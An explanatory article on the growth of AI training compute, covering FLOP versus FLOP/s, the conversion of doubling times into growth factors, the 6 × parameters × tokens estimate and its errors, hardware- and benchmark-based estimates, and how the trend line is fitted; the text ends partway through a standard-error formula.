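# The six-month doubling of AI training compute and how much measurement error matters

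## Training compute and what a six-month doubling means

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, nearly all of them multiplications and additions, used to train an artificial intelligence model. Training means repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the data. According to *Data on AI Models*, a database of more than 3,000 models kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, the training compute of notable models has doubled roughly every six months since 2010. Epoch AI calls a model notable if it has many citations, a state-of-the-art result, historical importance or wide use. By comparison, Moore's law, an older trend in chip-making, implies a doubling about every two years.

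*Please Report Your Compute*, a viewpoint article in *Communications of the ACM*, puts the training compute of the Perceptron, a 1958 learning machine, at 700,000 operations and that of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at up to 3 × 10²⁵. The difference is almost 20 orders of magnitude.

Forecasters track training compute partly because they can measure it. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) attributed progress in AI to better algorithms, more data and more compute, and singled out compute as "unusually quantifiable". Algorithmic ingenuity and data quality have no agreed unit. Compute also correlates with capability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes the scaling laws behind this: a language model's prediction error falls in a regular way as developers add compute, data and parameters, so they can estimate the gain before paying for a training run. Epoch AI's 2024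 analysis, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, calls compute "the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have". The correlation is loose in places, though. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 80 to 90 percent of the performance differences among the most capable models to training compute, but finds that a single company can produce two models that differ more than 40-fold in how efficiently they use it. A gap that large easily outweighs a twofold difference in compute, but not the roughly 5,000-fold growth in compute at the frontier in the same data.

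### FLOP and FLOP/s

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. Some authors count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, others as two. FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. The difference is like that between kilometres and kilometres per hour. People often confuse the two units because "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" are both used as abbreviations for either.

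A small example from Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, shows how a speed turns into a quantity. OpenAI reported that it had trained the large version of ImageGPT, an image model of 2020, for roughly 2,500 V100-days, which is the work of one V100 chip running for 2,500 days, or of 250 such chips running for ten. The V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, since chips spend time waiting for data, and Epoch AI assumed that this one achieved 30 percent of it, a share known as utilization. With 86,400 seconds in a day:

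2,500 days × 86,400 s/day × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Doubling the number of days doubles the FLOP and leaves the speed of the chip where it was.

Older work often uses the petaflop/s-day, a quantity of compute equal to 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations. OpenAI likened it to the kilowatt-hour, which also multiplies a rate by a time. ImageGPT's total is about 94 petaflop/s-days.

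The distinction between FLOP and FLOP/s matters when comparing figures. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would need 31 million seconds, or about a year, to do the same training. The 31 million is a length of time, so it doesn't mean that GPT-3 is 31 million times bigger than the machine.

### Exponential growth, level and slope

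A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. The growth factor is the factor for one year. At 4x a year, a starting value of 1 becomes 4, then 16, then 64, and exceeds a million after ten years.

Training compute has grown so much that it is hard to show on a chart with a linear scale. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3, and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, which it lists as the largest known training run. On a linear chart one metre tall with Grok 4 at the top, GPT-3 would be about 0.6 millimetres above the bottom and AlexNet about a nanometre.

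On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios. Each step up the axis multiplies the value by ten, and a factor of ten is called an order of magnitude. If every order of magnitude takes up ten centimetres, GPT-3 lies 58 centimetres above AlexNet and Grok 4 another 32 centimetres above GPT-3. Steady exponential growth, which on an ordinary chart hugs the floor and then shoots up, becomes a straight line here. Written out, with C for training compute and t for the number of years since some chosen date:

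log₁₀ C = a + b × t

The level, a, is the height of the line at the chosen date. The slope, b, is measured in orders of magnitude per year, so compute grows by a factor of 10^b each year. Two parallel lines have the same slope but different levels.

GPT-3 used about 660,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet, a difference of 5.8 orders of magnitude, and was released 7.7 years later. The line joining the two models therefore has a slope of 0.76 orders of magnitude per year, which means that compute grew by a factor of nearly 5.8 each year. Two hand-picked models are a poor basis for a trend, so researchers estimate the slope and growth factor by fitting a line to many models.

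An extrapolation needs a starting level and a growth rate. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI started from GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, and calculated how much compute the largest model of December 2023 would have used if growth had been constant. Growth of 4x a year gives 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 5x gives 8 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra, which came out that month, was 5 × 10²⁵. Although the two growth rates are close, the projections differ by a factor of two after three and a half years.

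### Converting between units of growth

Writers report the same slope in three ways: as a growth factor, as a doubling time, or in orders of magnitude per year. Getting from one to another takes a line of algebra. If compute multiplies by g each year, then after T months it has multiplied by g raised to the power T/12. The doubling time is the T at which that multiple equals 2. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives (T/12) × log₂ g = 1, and so:

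doubling time in months = 12 / log₂(growth factor)

Training compute that grows 4x a year doubles every six months, because log₂ 4 = 2 doublings a year. At 4.4x a year, it doubles about 2.14 times a year (log₂ 4.4), or once every 12 / 2.14 ≈ 5.6 months. The slope in orders of magnitude per year is the base-10 logarithm of the annual growth factor.

| Growth factor per year | Doublings per year | Doubling time (months) | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over five years |
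|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 2.00 | 6.0 | 0.60 | about 1,000x |
| 4.4x | 2.14 | 5.6 | 0.64 | about 1,650x |
| 5x | 2.32 | 5.2 | 0.70 | about 3,100x |
| 11.5x | 3.52 | 3.4 | 1.06 | about 200,000x |

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4x a year for notable models since 2010 and 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020. OpenAI reported in 2018 that compute for the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is equivalent to 11.5x a year.

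Epoch AI rounds the doubling time to "roughly every six months", but the growth rate given alongside it, 4.4x a year, means a doubling every 5.6 months. Using six months instead of 5.6 makes a ten-year projection too low by a factor of 2.6. OpenAI likewise described its 3.4-month doubling as growth of "roughly a factor of 10 each year", though a factor of exactly ten would mean a doubling every 3.6 months.

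Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI has argued that doubling time, though popular, is the wrong unit for this work. He grants that it is intuitive and familiar to policymakers, but he finds doubling times awkward to combine. Suppose that spending on a training run doubles every 0.6 years and that the FLOP a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years. Compute per run is the product of the two, so it doubles every 1 / (1/0.6 + 1/2.5) years, or 0.48, which is hard to work out mentally. In orders of magnitude per year, the same two rates are 0.50 and 0.12, which add up to 0.62.

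The unit also makes it easy to calculate how long a given increase will take. One of Sevilla's examples uses "effective" compute, which counts better algorithms as extra operations. If hardware, investment and algorithms together add 1.0 order of magnitude per year, going from 10²⁵ to 10³⁰ takes five years, or ten at half that pace.

He adds that doubling times behave strangely under uncertainty, and that he and his colleagues once took a set of results for a mistake because the doubling times ranged from days to years. This happens because a doubling time is the reciprocal of a slope, so it becomes very large as the slope approaches zero. For example, Epoch AI's 2024 analysis estimated growth of 4.4x a year from February 2022 to May 2024, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. In orders of magnitude per year, that is 0.64, with a nearly symmetrical range of 0.18 to 1.07. Converted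 to a doubling time, the same estimate is 5.6 months, with a lopsided range of 3.4 to 20.5 months.

Percentages are also confusing at these growth rates. Growth of 4x a year is an increase of 300 percent. Sevilla recalls telling people that models had grown by 200 percent, meaning they had tripled, and some people took that as doubling.

One objection to Sevilla's proposal was that few readers have any feel for "0.1 orders of magnitude", and that doublings per year would add up just as neatly. That seems right, because rates in any logarithmic unit can be added, so the choice of base depends on what the audience can picture. Epoch AI itself has not settled on one unit. Its public dashboard, *Trends in AI*, lets readers choose whether to see the growth in training compute for frontier language models as 5x per year, a doubling time of 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude per year.

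### The size of the errors

These rates are given to two significant figures, but the compute estimates behind them are much rougher. In 2018, OpenAI aimed to estimate each model's compute to within a factor of 2 to 3. Epoch AI grades each record in its database by the least certain of that record's main figures and gives each grade a 90 percent interval: a factor of 3 either way for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and about 31 for "Speculative". GPT-4, one of the best-known models in the series, is graded "Speculative" because Epoch AI had to rely on secondhand reports about its hardware and training time.

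When training compute grows 4x a year, an error of a factor of 2 equals six months of growth, a factor of 3 equals nine and a half months, a factor of 10 equals twenty months, and a factor of 31 equals about two and a half years. An estimate of one model's training compute may be wrong by a factor of two or more, so the error in a single data point may equal more months of growth than a doubling time of 5.2 months. What can forecasters still learn from the trend when individual estimates are this uncertain?

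## How the operations in a training run are counted or estimated

When a developer publishes the training compute of a model, Epoch AI enters that figure in its database. For other models, it estimates the compute by counting the operations that the model's design and training data call for, multiplying the speed of the chips by the time they ran, or inferring the compute from the model's test scores. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it has enough information, because hardware estimates usually require a guess about utilization.

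### Six operations per parameter per token

Most counts of the operations used to train language models rely on one short formula, which applies to transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this type of neural network. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies these lists by matrices, which are rectangular grids of parameters.

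A matrix that turns a list of three numbers into a list of two has six parameters. Each output is a sum of three products, which takes three multiplications and, if the running total starts at zero, three additions. The two outputs together take 12 operations, or two per parameter. The ratio is the same for a matrix of any size. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the number of operations needed to pass T tokens through a matrix of P by M parameters as 2 × T × P × M. The forward pass, from the input to the model's prediction, therefore takes about two operations per parameter for each token.

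Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how a small change in each parameter would change the prediction error. It starts at the last layer and carries an error signal back towards the first. At each matrix, this takes two multiplications of the same size as the one in the forward pass. One combines the error signal with the matrix's original inputs, which shows how to adjust the parameters. The other carries the error signal through the matrix to the layer before, where the same calculation starts again. Each costs two operations per parameter, so the backward pass costs four, and altogether:

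training compute ≈ (2 + 4) × parameters × tokens = 6 × parameters × tokens

Papers usually estimate training compute as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) introduced the estimate of 6N operations per token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so each training token requires about 10¹² operations, and its 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute correspond to about 300 billion tokens. An error in either input changes the estimate proportionally, so doubling the token count doubles the estimated compute.

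The 2:1 ratio between the backward and forward passes is approximate. Epoch AI's guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* lists ratios from 1:1 to 3:1. The ratio is 1:1 for a network's first layer, which has no earlier layer to send an error signal to. It can reach 3:1 when a developer adjusts the parameters after every few examples, because the adjustments then have to be counted too. A ratio of 1:1 across a whole network would change the 6 in the formula to 4, and a ratio of 3:1 would change it to 8. Large language models stay close to 2:1 because the first layer is a small part of the network and adjustments are rare. Kaplan and colleagues made one adjustment for every 524,288 tokens in most of their runs. Epoch AI's guide is not quite consistent, since its main text multiplies the forward pass by 3 to get the total and its appendix on recurrent networks multiplies by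 3.5, which gives a result 17 percent higher.

### One operation or two

The formula counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. Many chips do both in a single instruction, called a fused multiply-add, so some authors count the pair as one operation and get totals half as large for the same training run.

In 2021, Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI governance and computing, wrote in an appendix to his series *Transformative AI and Compute* that authors often mix up FLOP and multiply-adds. Some equate the two, while others count two FLOP per multiply-add. Both conventions have some basis in hardware. A chip with a fused multiply-add unit performs the pair in nearly the same time as a single operation, while a chip without one performs the multiplication and the addition as separate steps.

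Kaplan and colleagues, whose paper popularised the formula, wrote that a forward pass takes roughly 2N "add-multiply operations". The 2 already counts both the multiplication and the addition, but the phrase is easy to misread as 2N pairs, which would give 4N FLOP.

Epoch AI counts a multiply-add as two FLOP, mainly because chip makers do. NVIDIA calculates a chip's peak speed by multiplying the number of cores by the clock rate and then by two, since each core can do one multiply-add per clock cycle. Counting a multiply-add as one operation and then dividing by NVIDIA's peak speed gives half the true utilization. OpenAI's 2018 analysis also counted additions and multiplications separately, so it had to convert some published figures. The paper on ResNet, an image classifier, gave 11.4 billion multiply-adds per forward pass, which OpenAI doubled and then multiplied by three to cover the forward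 and backward passes.

Careful authors now say which counting rule they use. *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026) counts each multiply-add as two operations. It includes only matrix multiplications, leaving out minor steps such as normalization, which rescales the numbers between layers. Epoch AI warns that some tools that count operations automatically treat a multiply-add as one FLOP rather than two.

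Heim explained the ambiguity but did not think it important when training compute was doubling every six months. It had been important in his earlier research on fitting AI models onto small embedded devices, where he needed error bars "smaller than one order of magnitude". He added that it often confuses people whose own estimates do not add up. His post therefore already argues, in a few sentences and without a calculation, that coarse counting is good enough for the trend but not for precise estimates. A factor of two is only six months of growth, which gives his argument some support, but the effect on a fitted line depends on how many of the models have the same error.

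### Where the formula goes wrong

Even with an agreed rule for multiply-adds, 6 × parameters × tokens is an approximation. It counts only multiplications by parameters and assumes that every token passes through every parameter once in each direction.

**Attention.** In the step called attention, a transformer relates each token to the others in the text by multiplying lists computed from the tokens with one another. These multiplications involve no parameters, so the formula misses them. Suppose that a text has s tokens and that the model represents each as a list of w numbers, its width. In each layer, comparing one token with all s tokens costs 2sw operations, and combining the results costs another 2sw. The backward pass triples this to 12sw. How To Scale Your Model assumes a typical layer with 16w² parameters, which cost 96w² operations per token. The ratio of attention to everything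 the formula counts is then:

12sw / 96w² = s / 8w

In a model with a width of 8,192, attention adds 3 percent to the formula's result when training texts are 2,048 tokens long, 12.5 percent at 8,192 tokens and 100 percent at 65,536. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore attention because most of their training texts were 1,024 tokens long. Ignoring it causes a larger error in small models because they are narrower. *ForgeTrain* (2026), which describes training software written by AI, reports that attention accounts for 18.8 percent of all operations in a 0.5-billion-parameter model at 4,096 tokens.

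Estimates of the number of operations used by attention also differ by a factor of two. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) notes that two other papers count twice as many as Kaplan and colleagues. One choice that produces such a gap is whether to count comparisons that the model masks out. A standard language model must not see the words it is supposed to predict, so a mask hides all later tokens, and on average only half of the comparisons matter. *ForgeTrain* counts only that half, while the s / 8w above includes all of them. For some models the full count is correct. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) examines diffusion language models, which fill in blanks using the text on both sides. Their attention uses about twice as many operations as that of a standard model of the same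 size, and accounts for about 30 percent of all operations in small models.

A language model stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. Looking up a list takes no arithmetic, but the model's final step does, because it multiplies the output by a second matrix to get a probability for every token. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the stored lists from the parameter count, N, and left out the cost of the final step. Others include both. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares three formulas in current use, one without the vocabulary, one with it and one that adds attention, and finds that the choice changes the scaling laws fitted to the results.

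Including or excluding the vocabulary matrices makes little difference to the count in large models. A 16-billion-parameter example in *How To Scale Your Model*, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, has less than 2 percent of its parameters in the two matrices. In the small models of *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), the share is between 15 and 67 percent. At 67 percent, including both matrices gives 1.5 times the correct number of operations, and excluding both gives half. The error shrinks as models grow because the vocabulary matrices grow in proportion to the model's width, while the other layers grow with the square of the width.

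**Recomputation.** The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, which take up a great deal of memory. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that a 64-layer model of width 8,192, processing four million tokens at a time, would need about 84 terabytes to store them. Developers often discard intermediate results and compute them again when the backward pass needs them. In full recomputation, which *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) describes, the chips run the whole forward pass a second time. This raises the number of operations per parameter by 33 percent, from six to eight.

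Repeating only the attention multiplications requires fewer extra operations. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) estimates the increase at about s / 6w, or 4 percent for a width (w) of 8,192 and texts (s) of 2,048 tokens. The same paper distinguishes "model FLOPs", which the calculation needs, from "hardware FLOPs", which the chips carry out. Taken literally, the number of operations used to train a model is the hardware figure, but the formula gives the model figure.

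Mixture-of-experts models contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts do no computation for that token, so the formula should use the number of active parameters, not the total. In Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, eight of the 128 experts in each layer, or one in sixteen, process a given token. Every token also passes through shared parts such as attention, so the active share of all parameters is higher, at about 3 billion of 30 billion, as the model's name indicates. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the carbon emissions of training, replaces total with active parameters and adds a correction for the router.

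Using the total parameter count in the formula instead of the active count causes a much larger error than any of the choices above. According to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, a guide to counting compute, DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. Using the total would overstate its training compute 18-fold.

Some models process different inputs with different sets of parameters. OpenCLIP, for example, has one network for images and another for captions, so multiplying all of its parameters by all of its inputs, as C ≈ 6ND does, counts combinations that never occur. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) compared methods of predicting the best model size for a given amount of compute, and one that relied on this formula worked for ordinary language models but failed for OpenCLIP.

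Convolutional networks, which dominated the early years of the trend, apply the same parameters at many positions in an image, so Epoch AI recommends counting two operations per connection instead of two per parameter. Its guide gives an invented example with 16 filters of 125 parameters each, applied at 40,000 positions in each image. That makes 80 million multiply-adds, or 1.6 × 10⁸ FLOP. The guide's answer is 1.024 × 10¹², which is 6,400 times as much, because the calculation squares the height and width of the image instead of the size of the filter. The layer table in Epoch AI's database documentation contains the same error. An error this large would stand out on a chart of real models, but an error of a factor of two or three would not.

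The table compares these choices. The effects of attention, vocabulary and recomputation depend on the model, so it gives examples.

| Choice | Effect on the count |
|---|---|
| Count a multiply-add as one operation instead of two | Half as many operations |
| Leave out attention, width 8,192 | 3 percent too low at 2,048 tokens, 50 percent too low at 65,536 tokens |
| Leave out attention, 0.5-billion-parameter model | 19 percent too low at 4,096 tokens |
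| Count comparisons that the mask hides | Doubles the attention part only |
| Include both vocabulary matrices, or neither | Less than 1 percent off in a 16-billion-parameter model; 1.5 times too high or half the correct value where they hold 67 percent of parameters |
| Include full recomputation | 33 percent higher |
| Include recomputed attention only | 4 percent higher at width 8,192 and 2,048 tokens |
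| Use total instead of active parameters for DeepSeek-V3 | 18 times too high |

What the total represents also depends on whether operations on shorter, less precise numbers count in full and on which stages of training it includes. Epoch AI counts every operation equally, whatever the number format, and records fine-tuning, the later adjustment of a finished model, separately.

### Chips, time and utilization

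When a developer discloses its hardware but not its model, researchers can estimate training compute from:

number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Epoch AI estimated that training ImageGPT took 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. OpenAI had published only the GPU time, 2,500 V100-days, so Epoch AI had to assume the number format and the utilization. It assumed 16-bit numbers because a large company trained the model in 2020, and so used the V100's peak speed for that format, 125 trillion FLOP/s. It normally assumes a utilization of 30 to 40 percent, and chose 30 percent here because the V100 reaches that peak only when the network's dimensions suit its specialised circuits. Assuming 40 percent would give 1.1 × 10²² FLOP.

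Not knowing a training run's numerical precision can make a compute estimate more uncertain than not knowing the utilization. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model on one V100 chip for a week, but not the precision or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits. Epoch AI puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of four.

Evidence on utilization comes from experiments and from companies' own reports. Epoch AI measured 30 to 75 percent for image networks on single chips. For large runs on many chips, its guide cites 25 percent for GPT-3, 43 to 52 percent for a team from NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft that was trying to maximize utilization, and 56.5 percent for Google's LaMDA. Epoch AI's documentation now gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large distributed runs. An estimate at one end of that range is off by a factor of 1.7 if the true value is at the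 other end. The error could be much larger for an inefficient run, since one estimate in the guide is 10 percent for developers who do not "optimize hard".

Measures of utilization also differ in whether they count recomputation. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* explains that model FLOPs utilization, a common measure, counts only the operations in the formula, while hardware FLOPs utilization also counts repeated ones. With full recomputation, the hardware measure is a third higher for the same run. Multiplying peak speed by each measure therefore gives two different values of training compute, which are both correct but count different operations.

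When the type of chip is unknown, Epoch AI's guide suggests using the average peak speed of chips in papers from the same year, based on 35 publications. The average for 32-bit operations rises from 9.4 trillion FLOP/s in 2018 to 68 trillion in 2019, so dating a model to 2019 instead of 2018 would raise its estimated compute sevenfold.

Where researchers know both the design and the hardware, they can compare the two methods. OpenAI did this for AlexNet and obtained 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by counting and 5.0 × 10¹⁷ from hardware. For four other systems, its printed results differ by 9 to 41 percent. The 9 percent figure, for the translation model Seq2Seq, reflects an arithmetic error. The listed inputs multiply to 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, not the printed 7.3 × 10¹⁸, and correcting this widens the gap to about 40 percent. In a similar comparison, Epoch AI found that the methods differed by at most a factor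 of 1.7.

In a more recent check, *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and converted this to 2.5 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million. But the conversion depends on an assumed speed, which works out to about 320 trillion FLOP/s per chip from the two predicted figures. A higher assumed speed would have produced fewer hours and a worse match.

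This encouraging agreement comes from well-documented models, because comparing the methods requires knowing the network's design, the amount of data, the chips and the training time. When developers disclose less, estimates rely on larger guesses. For example, OpenAI's 2018 figure for Google's Neural Machine Translation system started from the hardware Google had published for a research version. The production version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but passed over it once instead of ten times, so training it would have taken 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI multiplied the research figure by 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100. The result is uncertain by a factor of about three in either direction, and uncertainty about utilization adds to this.

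Developers could avoid most of these assumptions by measuring the operations while the chips run. Epoch AI tried several profilers, programs that record what a chip is doing, and found that none could reliably measure a full training run. Most gave wrong values when the backward pass was included. Outsiders could not use a profiler on published models, since they cannot rerun the training.

### Three figures for the 2017 Transformer

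Reasonable-looking estimates of training compute can differ widely even when developers publish almost everything, as they did for the original Transformer. Its larger version, a translation system, has 213 million parameters. Vaswani and colleagues trained it for 300,000 steps on eight P100 chips, which took 3.5 days. Each step used about 25,000 tokens in the source language and 25,000 in the target language.

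| Method | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's count, layer by layer | 6.97 × 10¹⁸ |
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Vaswani and colleagues, from hardware | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

Each training step contains 50,000 tokens, but the formula should use 25,000. The Transformer has an encoder, which processes the source text, and a decoder, which produces the translation. Each token passes through only about half of the network, so a pair of tokens, one from each language, takes about as much computation as one token passing through all of it. The result is 6 × 213 million × 25,000 × 300,000 = 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Using 50,000 tokens would give 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is closer to the published figure but wrongly assumes that every token passes through the whole network.

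Epoch AI gets its lower figure by adding up the layers. It estimates that the forward pass takes 2.6 million FLOP per token in each attention block and 17 million in each feed-forward block. The model has six encoder layers and six decoder layers, and each encoder-decoder pair contains three attention blocks and two feed-forward blocks. The twelve layers together take about 2.5 × 10⁸ FLOP per token, and the final vocabulary matrix adds 6.1 × 10⁷. Multiplying the total of 3.1 × 10⁸ by three to include the backward pass, and then by 25,000 tokens and 300,000 steps, gives 6.97 × 10¹⁸.

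This count should have been close to the formula's result, since attention over short sentences takes little compute. The difference comes mainly from an error in the input length used for the attention blocks. Each block has 16 parts, called heads, which produce lists of 64 numbers. Epoch AI's calculation also uses 64 as the length of the heads' input, but in the design that Vaswani and colleagues describe, every head receives the full list of 1,024 numbers. With the correct input length, an attention block takes 8.5 million FLOP per token instead of 2.6 million, and the total rises to 9.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, within 3 percent of the formula's result.

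Epoch AI checked its description of the network by adding up the parameters and got 210 million, close to the published 213 million, but only because two errors nearly cancelled. The short input removes about 53 million parameters from the attention blocks, while counting three separate vocabulary matrices instead of the Transformer's single shared one adds about 54 million. The added matrices are mostly lookup tables, which require no operations, so the errors don't cancel in the compute estimate.

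The published 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP is higher because it in effect assumes nearly full utilization. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied the training time by eight chips and by 9.5 trillion FLOP/s. They called that speed an estimate of what each chip sustained, but it is about the P100's rated peak. If the training took 9.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, the chips averaged about 4 trillion FLOP/s each, or 42 percent of the assumed speed, which is ordinary. The best estimate is therefore between 9 × 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the published figure is about 2.4 times too high.

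### Inferring compute from test scores

Developers of many leading models disclose neither the design nor the hardware. In these cases, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from a model's scores on standard tests, or benchmarks. It collects the scores of many models, including some with known training compute, such as Meta's Llama 3. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates scores to compute. The estimate for a model of unknown compute is the amount at which the curve reaches that model's score. Epoch AI combines several benchmarks, checks whether the result changes much when it leaves some out, and adjusts it for anything it knows about the developer's chips.

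The method assumes that models with equal scores used similar amounts of compute. But *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found more than 40-fold differences in efficiency between models from a single company. If a developer has found a better training method, its model will score higher than others trained with the same compute, and the estimate will be too high. Epoch AI limits this problem by fitting the curves to models of similar efficiency. For its estimates of leading language models from 2024, it used only models at least roughly as efficient as the Llama 3 family. This helps only if the unknown model is about as efficient as the ones used for the fit, which is hard to check when its developer publishes nothing.

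These estimates are also useless for testing whether compute predicts benchmark scores, because they are based on the assumption that it does. Epoch AI labels them in the database so that researchers can remove them from such analyses.

Epoch AI sometimes gives a range instead of a single value. In its estimate of OpenAI's spending on compute, it gave most of the company's models a low and a high value for training compute, with a 10 percent chance that the true value is below the low one and a 10 percent chance that it is above the high one. For one large run, it estimated compute from the hardware, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, and allowed for a training time of 90 to 165 days.

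### Epoch AI's confidence grades

The table shows what Epoch AI's three grades would mean for an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP. A 90 percent interval should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

| Grade | 90 percent interval | Range for 10²⁵ FLOP | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ | Published figures, or hardware data with only the utilization missing |
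| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | Several ambiguous details, such as the number format |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶ | Plausible ranges for unpublished hardware and training time |

The GPT-4 estimate has the loosest grade. Epoch AI calculated it by multiplying figures from secondhand reports, so any errors in those figures multiply too. If the number of chips, the training time and the utilization were each wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the estimate would be wrong by a factor of eight.

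The grades are judgements about the quality of the sources, and they can mislead in both directions. Epoch AI treats a directly reported value as "Confident" because it considers that such a value leaves little room for error. The published compute figure for the 2017 Transformer would qualify, yet it is 2.4 times the best estimate, which is most of the factor of 3 that the grade permits. A grade also reflects whichever of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size is least certain. If a developer published its training compute but only hinted at the number of parameters, the record would get a low grade even though the compute was well known. Reading the grades as error bars on compute alone therefore overstates the uncertainty for some models.

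## How the growth trend is fitted and what it shows

Researchers calculate the growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of estimated training compute against date. This calculation is standard, but deciding which models to include is harder and often affects the result more.

### From a list of models to a growth rate

For *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected 123 models published since 1952. Each model's paper had to describe a system that learns, report experiments and advance the state of the art. It also had to pass at least one test of importance, such as having more than 1,000 citations. Papers from 2020 onwards had little time to collect citations, so the team used its judgement to choose among them. It then left out five models that used far less compute than others of their time, often in fields new to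 machine learning, such as poker. Epoch AI's database grew out of this list.

Each model also needs a date, usually its publication date, which can be months after training ended. AlphaGo Master, a Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, beat professional players online in January 2017, but Epoch AI's table of notable models dates it to October. If compute grows 4x a year, it grows 2.8x in those nine months.

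The next step is to take the logarithm of each model's training compute, because a line fitted to the raw numbers would depend almost entirely on the few largest models. On a logarithmic scale, a model with ten times the compute on the trend line for its date counts as much in 2012 as in 2025.

The standard method, least squares, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. If t is a model's date, y is the logarithm of its compute, and t̄ and ȳ are the averages over all models, the slope is:

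b = Σ (t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ (t − t̄)²

Five well-known models are enough to show how it works. GNMT is Google's Neural Machine Translation system.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | log₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012.75 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 17.67 |
| GNMT | 2016.74 | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 21.82 |
| GPT-3 | 2020.41 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 23.49 |
| GPT-4 | 2023.20 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 25.32 |
| Grok 4 | 2025.52 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 26.70 |

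The average date is 2019.72 and the average logarithm is 23.00. The numerator of the slope formula is 70.5 and the denominator is 103.7, so the slope is 0.68 orders of magnitude per year, or 4.8x a year. AlexNet affects the slope most because its date is farthest from the average. Without it, the slope falls to 0.56, or 3.6x a year.

The bootstrap measures this kind of sensitivity. It draws a new list of the same length at random from the original, so that some models appear more than once and others not at all, and fits a line to it. With five models, about a third of the draws leave out AlexNet. After 1,000 draws, the middle 90 or 95 percent of the slopes gives the interval. Sevilla and colleagues reported 95 percent intervals. In each draw, they also multiplied every compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two to allow for estimation errors.

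Real lists are much more scattered than these five models. In Epoch AI's table, the training compute of notable models from March 2023 ranges from 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP for DiT-XL/2, an image generator, to 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, a 35,000-fold difference. A fit to 428 notable models since 2010 has an R² of 0.60, so the date accounts for 60 percent of the variation in the logarithm of compute. Despite this scatter, the fit gives a growth rate of 4.7x a year, with a narrow 90 percent interval of 4.3x to 5.2x.

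The interval is narrow because the scatter averages out over hundreds of models. For a fit to n models, the standard error of the slope is:

b × √((1 − R²) / (R² × (n − 2)))

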